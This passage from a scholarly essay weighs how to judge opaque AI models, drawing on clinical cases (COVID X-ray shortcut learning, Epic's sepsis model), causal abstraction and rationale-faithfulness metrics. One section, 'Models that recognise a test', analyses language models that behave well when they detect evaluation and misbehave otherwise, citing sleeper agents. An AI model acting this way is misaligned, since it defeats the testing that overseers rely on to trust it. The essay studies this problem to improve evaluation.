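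Durán's objection to transparency rests on a notorious example. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals by their faces, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán holds that the network's classification does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. He argues that tracing the computation would not help, because it is circular to justify a classification with the same functions that produced it.

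This view is partly right, because an account of how a model made a prediction does not show that predictions made that way tend to be true. Showing that requires comparing the model with something outside it. But people who ask to understand a model usually want to make this comparison. Rudin wants judges to read a model's rules so that they can check them against what they know about crime. Durán grants in a footnote that an explanation might show that the face classifier ignored everything scientifically relevant, which would be an excellent reason to reject it. The example is a bigger problem for anyone who would rely on a test score alone, because Wu and Zhang's classifier had a very good one.

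Durán agrees that a score is not enough. He wants people to judge reliability by three types of indicator:

- *Technical performance* includes accuracy, validation against real data, the handling of errors, and the use of methods that have worked before. The software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, did badly on several of these.
- *Scientific practice* concerns whether experts chose the data sensibly and built accepted concepts and theories into the algorithm. The face classifier fails here, because it treats criminality as something visible and ignores law, psychology and the social sciences.
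- *Social assessment* covers debate, replication and further tests. When BenevolentAI, a program that searches a network of genes, diseases and drugs, proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19, other researchers objected that it might weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The debate helped to clarify who should not take it.

These additions make the theory more plausible, but they also bring it closer to its rival. To judge whether an algorithm uses accepted scientific concepts, someone has to know a lot about its contents. Scientists can inspect BenevolentAI's network of genes and drugs, but a deep neural network has no comparable part. Durán allows scientists to assess the outputs afterwards instead. This is reasonable for a proposed drug, which will go through clinical trials anyway, but it comes too late for a patient who needs an urgent decision. Durán also doesn't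 specify how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so two people could apply his theory to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

### Running a model at will

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, offers a more formal argument that nobody needs to look inside. Max Shen, a machine learning researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, arranges the kinds of access that a person can have to a model as a ladder:

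| Level | Access | Questions the person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know that the model exists | None |
| 1 | Knows about the model but can run it only to a limited extent | What do its inputs and outputs look like? |
| 2 | Can run the model at will but cannot see inside | How does it perform on any task and any data? |
| 3 | Can run the model at will and see inside | What has it learned, and how does it decide? |

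Shen claims that level 2 is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether a model deserves trust. The argument for sufficiency depends on what trust is about. One always trusts a model to do something in particular, and Shen calls a precise statement of this a contract. It specifies the data, the tasks and what counts as success. How much trust a model deserves is then a conditional probability:

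*P*(the model fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

Someone who can run the model on any data and any task can collect whatever evidence about its behaviour the contract requires. Level 2 is therefore enough, without seeing inside the model.

The claim that level 2 is necessary is more modest, and Shen makes it only for "many real problems". Reading a short program may be enough to trust it, but programmers still test the long ones they write. For some programs, certain questions can be settled only by running the program.

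The argument that a tested record is enough works in principle, but someone has to think of the right case to test, as with the asthma pattern. The tester also needs to know the correct answer, since running the model gives only its output. To recognise the low predicted risk for asthmatic patients as a mistake, a tester would have had to know what happens to them without intensive care, and the hospital records did not contain that.

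Shen concedes that looking inside a model may save a great deal of testing when nobody can collect data that match the contract, or when people cannot yet say precisely what they want from the model. Looking inside is especially good at exposing weaknesses. If a network recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, we can predict that it will fail on pictures without a spoon. Finding that a network has learned sensible things is much weaker evidence that it will succeed, and Shen thinks people should still test it. This seems right, and it means that understanding a model gives better grounds for distrusting it than for trusting it.

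### What nine out of ten supports

Shah describes a model that predicts a patient will die within 24 hours. He says a doctor deciding whether to call the family only needs to know that the model was right nine of the last ten times it made this prediction. One can calculate how much confidence such a record supports.

Suppose that each prediction of death has the same unknown chance *p* of being right, independently of the others. A 95% confidence interval leaves out the values of *p* that would make the observed record very surprising. Its lower end is the value at which nine or more correct predictions out of ten would occur only 2.5% of the time:

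10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.555

Its upper end is the value at which nine or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.997

A model that gets nine out of ten predictions right could be right barely more than half the time overall, or it could be almost never wrong. The same method gives an interval from about 88% to 92% for 900 correct predictions out of 1,000.

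Whether the short record is good enough depends on what the doctor does with the prediction. An unnecessary phone call does limited harm, so 55% may be enough to justify one, but it would be far too low for withdrawing treatment. If doctors did withdraw treatment whenever the model predicted death, its record would improve because some patients would die who would have lived with treatment.

Both intervals also assume that future patients resemble past ones. Suppose that none of the 1,000 patients had received an organ transplant. The record would then be consistent with any accuracy from 0 to 100% for transplant patients. If they make up a fifth of the cases at a new hospital, and the model is right about exactly 90% of the others, its overall accuracy there could be as low as 0.8 × 90% = 72% or as high as 92%. Correct predictions for three out of three transplant patients would raise the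 lower limit for this group only to 29%. Even if the 1,000 had included 20 transplant patients, the model could have been wrong about all of them and still been right about 900 patients overall.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they learned. The X-rays of infected patients came from a collection of 408 images from scientific articles and websites, and those of uninfected patients from a collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. A network could therefore score well by telling the two collections apart, without learning anything about the disease. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*.

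The networks did very well on new images from the same two collections, but they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models showed just as large a gap. The gap also remained when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so it was not due to positive patients whose X-rays looked normal.

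The team used saliency maps to find the shortcuts. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. Because such maps can mislead, the team then edited the images. When they swapped the side markers of an infected and an uninfected patient, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one.

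According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), several hospitals had installed the published model COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. The team audited hundreds of networks, and Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the architecture made little difference to the problem, while better data helped a lot.

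A defender of tested records can point out that testing on Spanish X-rays exposed the failure. But DeGrave and colleagues also found shortcuts that such a test would miss. Infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in the Spanish images too, and networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at a new hospital. If men are infected more often in both places, a network can use sex as a cue and still pass a test on X-rays from the new hospital.

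Even a cue that works everywhere can still mislead a doctor. She will take the result as evidence from the lungs and combine it with what she already knows, including the patient's sex, which she then counts twice. Testing the network on men and women separately would reveal this, but someone has to suspect it first. Later models have the problem too. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) reports saliency maps that highlight the lower lungs, as they should, but also breathing tubes, monitor wires and annotations.

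### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 33%. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught 18% of the cases. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

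*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) supports the Michigan result. It combines three outside studies of the model and gives an AUC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

The model was a form of logistic regression, one of the easiest kinds to read, so complexity cannot be the explanation. It was a black box only in Rudin's other sense, because its owner kept it private. It also had a tested record. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which do not capture what matters to doctors and patients. As with pneumonia, the tests had measured something other than what users needed to know.

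Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. It adds up many decision trees and is harder to read than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the old model at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. This is good evidence for the view that tests matter more than readability, since a hospital that insisted on the more readable model would have used the less accurate one.

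The new figures still need careful reading. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To catch that share, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or get too many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) criticises the common practice of judging such models once per patient, for example by the highest score. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 for whole visits but 0.76 for individual scores, which are what a doctor sees at the bedside. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old model.

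### Choosing the tests

The reliabilist can say that these were bad records and that better ones would solve the problem. Developers should test a model at many hospitals, each hospital should repeat the test on its own patients, and someone should keep checking for *drift*, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or habits change. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes that experts certify systems by checking predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, rather than trying to explain the predictions afterwards.

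Checking for drift is hard because using a model affects the outcomes used to judge it. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alarm may prompt those orders, which makes the alarm more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small, but they acknowledge that there is no standard solution to this problem.

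A deeper difficulty is knowing which tests to run. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, object that it is unclear how to judge when the evidence from testing is sufficient and diverse enough. Testers can vary the hospital, the scanner, the season, the patient's age and many other things, but the record itself doesn't show which of these matter. Knowing which inputs a model relies on can suggest what to test. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers after their saliency maps had highlighted them. The old sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so anyone who knows the model used them will want to test it on scores from before treatment began.

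So choosing good tests takes some knowledge of how a model might work, but often much less than mechanistic understanding. For the sepsis model, a list of inputs would have been enough. For the X-ray networks, it was enough to know that the images of infected and uninfected patients came from different places. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate network, with no access to the classifiers, to turn one kind of image into the other, and it altered the side markers and image borders. In Pittsburgh, the warning about asthma came from a different model trained on the same data. Testers need an idea of how a model could be right for the wrong reasons, and they can get it by studying either the data or the model.

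### Models that recognise a test

Knowing the data is less helpful if a model behaves differently because someone is testing it. Shen treats a model as a fixed function that always returns the same output for the same input. A language model that recognises tests can still fit this description, because a test question and a real request are different inputs. The model responds to the difference, which may be too slight for the testers to notice. The testers have then not sampled the real requests that Shen's contract covers.

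More testing does not correct this kind of error. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves half the time when it detects no test. Testers will see it misbehave in about 2.5% of tests. If they run 1,000 tests and find 25 failures, their 95% interval will run from about 1.6% to 3.7%, while the rate in real use is 50%. Running 100,000 tests would narrow the interval around the same wrong figure.

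Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents show that such a gap is possible, but not how often it arises unintentionally. Testers can narrow the gap by copying real requests as closely as they can, or by judging a model on its real use, where there is no test to recognise. But evidence from real use comes only once people are exposed to the harm, and it helps only if somebody can tell a bad output from a good one. Testers can instead look inside the model, for instance with a probe, for signs that it classifies a situation as a test, but they then give up the claim that level 2 access is always enough.

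## The view that a rationale must be true of the computation at a higher level

Some researchers want a model's prediction to be explained at the semantic level, in concepts the user already has, by a description that is also correct about how the model reached its output. A network's weights are accurate but useless to a doctor who asks why it made a prediction, while a readable sentence about symptoms may be false of the network if the program that wrote it never examined the network. Lindsey and colleagues came close to providing such a description in the case of the pregnant patient, where they showed by experiment that the model had used the concept of preeclampsia.

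A correct rationale must do more than give the same answers as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's internal steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 gives the right answer to 36 + 59 but describes steps the model did not take.

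This position depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If a model relies on patterns for which nobody has a concept, no description of them can be both true and in the user's terms.

### Testing an account by swapping its parts

*Causal abstraction* makes the demand precise. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that takes three digits and returns their sum. Someone proposes that it works like this:

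*S* = *x* + *y*
output = *S* + *z*

The outputs alone cannot confirm this, because a network that added *y* and *z* first would return the same sums. The researchers therefore guess which group of units holds *S* and test the guess with an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the group's activations. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), replace the group's activations with the recorded ones, and let the network finish. If the account is right, the group now holds 4 + 5 = 9 while *z* is still 3, so the network should return 12 instead of 6.

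A single swap is weak evidence because another account can predict the same result. If the group held *y* + *z*, the swap would bring in 5 + 6 = 11, the network would add *x* = 1, and the result would again be 12. Taking the activations from (4, 5, 9) instead would distinguish the two accounts, since the first still predicts 12 and the second predicts 1 + 14 = 15. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs. Geiger and colleagues require the network to match the account on all of them, and to pass similar tests for the units that hold *z*, before they call the account a causal abstraction of the network.

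In general, researchers need a translation *τ* from the network's states to the account's, and a translation *ω* from changes in the network to changes in the account. The account is a causal abstraction if, for every change *i* that *ω* covers,

*τ*(result of running the network with change *i*) = result of running the account with change *ω*(*i*)

Few accounts of real networks fit perfectly, and nobody can try every swap, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which the network gives the output that the account predicts. In the example, a group that held *y* + *z* would score 6.7% over all pairs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this score to measure faithfulness.

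Swaps can show whether a network uses the information in a group of units. A probe cannot, because it may find information that the network never uses, and Geiger and colleagues constructed a simple network in which this happens. They also applied their method to networks that judge how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of such cases right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the phrase-by-phrase logic they had proposed. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no sign of that logic.

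However, concepts rarely correspond to particular units. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, with both pairs matching or both differing. Researchers found no group of units that held the intermediate result "the first pair matches", but they found it after rotating the space of activations so that each new direction mixed several units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the swap test to concepts spread over many units.

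### Building the concepts in

Developers can also design a model so that an account in human terms is true of it. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced *concept bottleneck models* in 2020, with knee X-rays as one example. The first stage of the knee model estimates findings that a radiologist would name, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. The second stage grades the arthritis using only these estimates, not the image. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that estimate and see how the grade changes.

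Someone has to choose the concepts and label them in the training images, and the model may lose accuracy if they leave out a useful one. The first stage usually remains opaque, so the doctor learns that the model detected bone spurs but not how it did so.

A concept score may also encode information other than the concept it is named for. Suppose the first stage gives bone spurs a score of 0.95 in images from one hospital and 0.85 in images from another. A doctor reads both as "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. If one hospital treats sicker patients, this will improve the model's performance in training. Researchers call this *leakage*, and it means that a weight labelled "bone spurs" is partly a weight on something else, such as the hospital. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that concept scores encoded extra information of this kind,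 and that the obvious remedies did not fully remove it.

Passing on only "yes" or "no" leaves much less room for leakage but often lowers accuracy. One can also check for leakage by swapping the bone-spur scores of two patients who both have bone spurs. Without leakage, their grades should hardly change.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a looser method, which uses swaps during training to teach the network to behave as a chosen account predicts. *CAuSE* (2025) adapts this method to explain classifiers in ordinary language. It trains a second model to match a classifier's internal steps as well as its outputs, whereas the imitations Rudin criticises match only the outputs.

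### Putting activations into words

Nobody can list in advance every concept that a general language model needs. Some researchers therefore train one language model to describe another's activations in sentences. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that models can do this to some extent without special training, but do it much better after training on questions whose answers the trainers know. For example, if the activations come from a passage about Paris, the trainers can ask which city the passage is about.

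In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which do not need such answers. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a text. A second, the reconstructor, produces a reconstruction *ĥ* of the activation from this text alone. Training brings *ĥ* closer to *h*, for example by reducing the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². If the text omits something important, the reconstruction should be less accurate, so the verbaliser learns to put the content of the activation into words. It can also mention things that nobody thought to ask about. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, the method gave readable and informative descriptions for three Anthropic models, the most recent being Claude Opus 4.6.

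A good reconstruction does not show that the text is true. If the verbaliser always wrote "sad" for happy poems and "happy" for sad ones, the reconstructor could learn to reverse the words, and the error would stay low. Such a crude code is unlikely because both models start out as ordinary language models, but smaller inaccuracies can persist in the same way. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sums up the objection, which is that a text can identify an activation, as a serial number would, without explaining it.

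Researchers therefore check the descriptions in other ways, most simply by comparing them with the model's input text. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions contain false claims about this text, at a rate that does not fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that longer training made the descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

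Chen connects this with the aim of recovering a single activation. Suppose an activation is one number. One description implies that it is 4 or 6 with equal probability. Another implies that it is 5 three times out of four, and otherwise 3 or 7 with equal probability. In both cases the best guess is 5 and the expected squared error is 1, so training rewards both descriptions equally, even if one is better. Chen instead rewards the verbaliser according to the whole range of activations that fit its text. In tests on three families of models, this kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

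Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, test whether the descriptions help an auditor. Their tasks include finding out what a model knows but has not said, whether a hint misled it, and whether it silently made something up. Several changes, including letting the verbaliser use several layers and positions, together improved the results and reduced false claims. Performance on every task rose early in training, but further training made it worse on some.

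One could test whether the model used what a description mentions by editing the text, having the reconstructor turn it into an activation, and inserting that activation into the model. If the model used the diagnosis, changing "preeclampsia" to "gallbladder disease" in the text should also change the symptom the model suggests. This would be a swap with a sentence in place of the second input. How much the descriptions help in practice is uncertain, since the auditing agents in the work that Barez and colleagues cite gained no clear advantage from them.

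### How much falsehood is tolerable

Any account of a model's computation that is short enough to read will be false in places. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that people can still gain understanding from it, as they do from scientific models. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but shows the right lines, stations and connections. An engineer can use Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed, though the theory is strictly false. Páez calls such models "true enough" for a particular purpose, using the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase.

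The philosopher Will Fleisher used a similar argument in 2022 to defend post hoc explanations against the charge that they are only rationalisations. He argued that idealised scientific models also misrepresent what they describe, yet scientists learn from them.

This defence does not cover every false explanation. Páez discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who thinks vandals burned down a house when the cause was faulty wiring, and who therefore does not understand why it burned down. Newton's errors are negligible for a bridge, but the vandal story is wrong about the cause, which is what one wants to know. People who use a subway map also know that it distorts distances. Páez wants explanatory models to fit the original well, with their failures clearly stated, and to be easy enough for their users to follow. Since a closer fit usually makes a model harder to follow, the right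 balance depends on who is using it and for what.

A high score does not show that an account is true enough. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy relative to a probability distribution over swaps, so rare cases have little effect on the score. Suppose one pneumonia patient in 20 has asthma, and an account of the network leaves out asthma but is otherwise right. If each swap involves two patients picked at random, the chance that at least one has asthma is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The account would score above 90%, although it is wrong about the patients whom the network puts in danger.

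A slightly false account may sometimes be better than an exact one. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares two objects and wrongly treats one pair as the same. An account that lists this exception fits the network perfectly. But if people use the simpler account, that the network checks whether two objects are the same, they can call its answer for that pair a mistake. The simpler account may also be more useful for prediction. Someone deciding whether to rely on the network would also want to know about the exception.

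Páez also argues that people need some grasp of a model as a whole to say what it would do in other circumstances. He disagrees with those who think it enough to change the model's inputs and watch what happens, because he thinks this gives only weakly supported generalisations. He seems too pessimistic about models that one can run thousands of times, but his point holds for conditions that nobody has tried.

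### Many accounts of one network

A more serious problem is that incompatible accounts can pass the same tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network's internal structure contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation.

Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs *A* and *B* is 1. One can compute this as "*A* or *B*, but not both", or as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". These methods always give the same answer but take different intermediate steps.

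The researchers tried two common strategies. In the first, they looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, then for ways to read the units in each part as logical steps. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 readings each. In the second, they started with two candidate accounts and used swaps to find where the network might carry them out. Both accounts had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and the researchers found 159 ways to match them to the network.

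Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one explanation.

These experiments show that the criteria can fail to single out an explanation, but not how often they fail for large models. Exclusive or has only four inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so there are only 16 ordered pairs to swap. The sum of three digits has a million such pairs, which gives a wrong account many more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working parts in the last layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem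 to disappear in larger models should show why.

### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. To find a concept that is spread over many units, researchers need a mapping from activations to the parts of an account. They usually allow only rotations or similar linear mappings, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible mapping within each layer. They prove that any account that solves a task then fits any network, for all swaps between values that real inputs produce, under five assumptions:

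- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the account's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the result holds because a sufficiently complicated mapping can carry out the account's steps itself. Every layer still contains the whole input, so the mapping can recover it, compute the next step of the account, and set activations that lead to the required output. A perfect score is therefore little evidence of how the network computes.

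The team's experiments go beyond the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. Language models had to name the recipient in a sentence. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is Juana. On the account the team tested, a model first determines the order in which the names occur and then picks the right one. With flexible mappings, this account reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

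The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists. The mapping may not be learnable from limited data, and it may not work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. When they tested a learned mapping on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low. But learned mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test on new examples would not have revealed this problem.

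### Accounts of a stand-in

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study a different problem, which is that when researchers explain a model by studying a replacement network, like the one Lindsey and colleagues trained, their account may be true of the replacement but not of the model.

Ladner and Althoff measure how far the two can diverge in one layer. Given a set *H* of activations close to those that a sentence produces, they look for a number *δ* such that

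|original(*h*) − replacement(*h*)| ≤ *δ* for every *h* in *H*

in each component of the output. They prove that their algorithm never certifies a *δ* that is too small, provided that *H* is a box, which means that each component of the activation varies independently within a fixed range. This is a stronger guarantee than testing examples can give, but it covers one layer at a time. Present methods cannot yet follow the errors through a whole language model.

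In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew towards the later ones. Retraining one replacement network with the guarantee in mind reduced the certified bound by about 90%, so the gap partly results from how researchers usually train these networks.

Ladner and Althoff also show how an account can change under small disturbances. In their example, a prompt asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and four of the eight most active features concern biology, which might alert a safety auditor. They then found nearby activations for which none of these four remained in the top eight. But they searched the region spanned by the activations of paraphrases, and a point in that region need not correspond to any real sentence. A change in features may also reflect a real change in what the model is doing, since GPT-2 itself predicted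 a different next word for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word.

### What narrows the choice

The most common reply to the theorem about mappings is to restrict the mappings. In their philosophical article, Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an account depends on which mappings one allows. They think the choice should depend on what people want from an explanation, especially accurate predictions of new cases. Linear mappings have mostly been enough. In 2025 they knew of no concept in a trained large language model that required a non-linear mapping, though researchers had found such cases in small networks.

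The experiments by Sutter and colleagues give this reply some support. With linear mappings, the account of the Juana task came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. But Sutter and colleagues know of no formal reason to prefer linear mappings, and even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself. Restricting the mapping makes it harder for the mapping itself to produce a high score, but doesn't rule this out.

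Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, show which differences between descriptions are harmless. Suppose a model stores "has asthma" and "is over 65" separately. It could instead store "exactly one of these is true" and "is over 65". This loses no information, but setting asthma to "yes" now requires knowing whether the patient is over 65, so no single part stands for asthma any more. They consider accounts in which each concept has its own block of numbers, and prove that one can recode the numbers within each block, and move them to other positions, without damaging any such account. Any other reversible recoding breaks at least one such account, though not necessarily all of them. The theorem takes the blocks as given, so it does not settle which blocks are right.

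Méloux and colleagues also consider whether people need a single account. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, and use whichever is more convenient. If two accounts of a model predict the same output for every input, a doctor can likewise use either to foresee the model's mistakes. But if one account of a lender's model includes a step that infers the applicant's race and another does not, it matters which is true. If two accounts predict different outputs for an untried input, running the model on that input will show that at least one is wrong.

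## How the adequacy of a rationale is measured

Most attempts to score rationales don't examine the model's internal steps. Researchers take the reason offered for one prediction, often a few words from the input, and check whether the model makes the same prediction from those words alone, whether it still makes that prediction without them, or whether a reader can use them to predict what the model will do. These tests are sensible, but a bad rationale can pass any of them.

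### Words that are enough

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, required a rationale to be short and to suffice for the prediction. They trained two networks together. A *generator* reads the whole text and selects some of its words. An *encoder*, which is the part that predicts, receives only the selected words. Let *z*ₜ be 1 if the generator selects word *t* and 0 if it does not. For a text *x* with the correct rating *y*, training lowers the average of

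cost = ‖enc(*z*, *x*) − *y*‖² + *λ*₁ Σ *z*ₜ + *λ*₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error of a prediction made from the selected words alone. The second adds *λ*₁ for every selected word, which keeps the rationale short. The third adds *λ*₂ whenever the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases. Three adjacent words in the middle of a text add 3*λ*₁ + 2*λ*₂, while three scattered ones add 3*λ*₁ + 6*λ*₂. The generator is trained without labels showing which words are right. A text of 145 words, the average in the study, allows 2¹⁴⁵ selections, so the researchers estimated the average total of the three terms from a few random selections.

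The texts were beer reviews with separate star ratings for appearance, smell and palate. If the model predicts five stars for appearance, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect. For appearance, 96% of the words that the generator selected were in sentences marked as being about appearance, compared with 38% for an older method based on word pairs and 81% for a network whose rationale was the words it had learned to weight most. For palate, the generator's figure was 80%.

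These results were impressive in 2016, but they measure agreement with people, which is evidence that the rationales were plausible. They were also hard to repeat on other tasks. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, and tried the same design with newer networks. When they trained the system without the marked passages, its selections had no measurable overlap with them on five of the seven datasets. On two of those five, the training had failed. On a fact-checking dataset, however, the system predicted verdicts about as well as a version that had learned from the marked passages, so good predictions are not evidence that the selected words would make sense to a person.

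### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues also proposed two scores for faithfulness, which don't depend on human markings and work for any model that gives probabilities. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer when it reads the full text, *m*(*r*) the probability it gives to the same answer when it reads only the rationale, and *m*(*x*∖*r*) the probability when it reads the text without the rationale. Then

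sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)
comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*∖*r*)

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and predicts a return to hospital with probability 0.90. It gives 0.85 when it reads only the rationale and 0.30 when it reads everything else. The scores are

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05
comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

Despite its name, a low sufficiency score is good. Here it means that the model is almost as confident with the rationale alone as it was originally. A high comprehensiveness score is also good, and 0.60 means that the model loses most of its confidence without the rationale. A negative comprehensiveness score would mean that removing the rationale made the model more confident.

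Both scores are necessary because a note can contain the same evidence twice. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for the prediction, and the rationale quotes only one. If the model gives 0.90 for the full note, 0.88 for the rationale and 0.87 for the rest, sufficiency is an excellent 0.02 but comprehensiveness is only 0.03. The rationale supports the prediction but leaves out a second reason that a doctor would want to check. Length also matters, since a rationale that quotes the entire text has perfect sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the scores over selections of fixed size, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and compare them with random selections. On film reviews, words chosen by LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for random words.

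### Texts with holes in them

The fall from 0.90 to 0.30 may be due to the unfamiliar form of the text rather than the loss of evidence. The model was trained only on complete notes, so notes with sentences missing were new to it.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example. Someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank marker. The marker never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents, such as the random numbers from which training started. Each importance score compares the model's output for a word with its output for the marker. Hase and colleagues object because people expect such scores to reflect what the model learned from its data, though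 they do not deny that the model's confidence changes when a word is removed.

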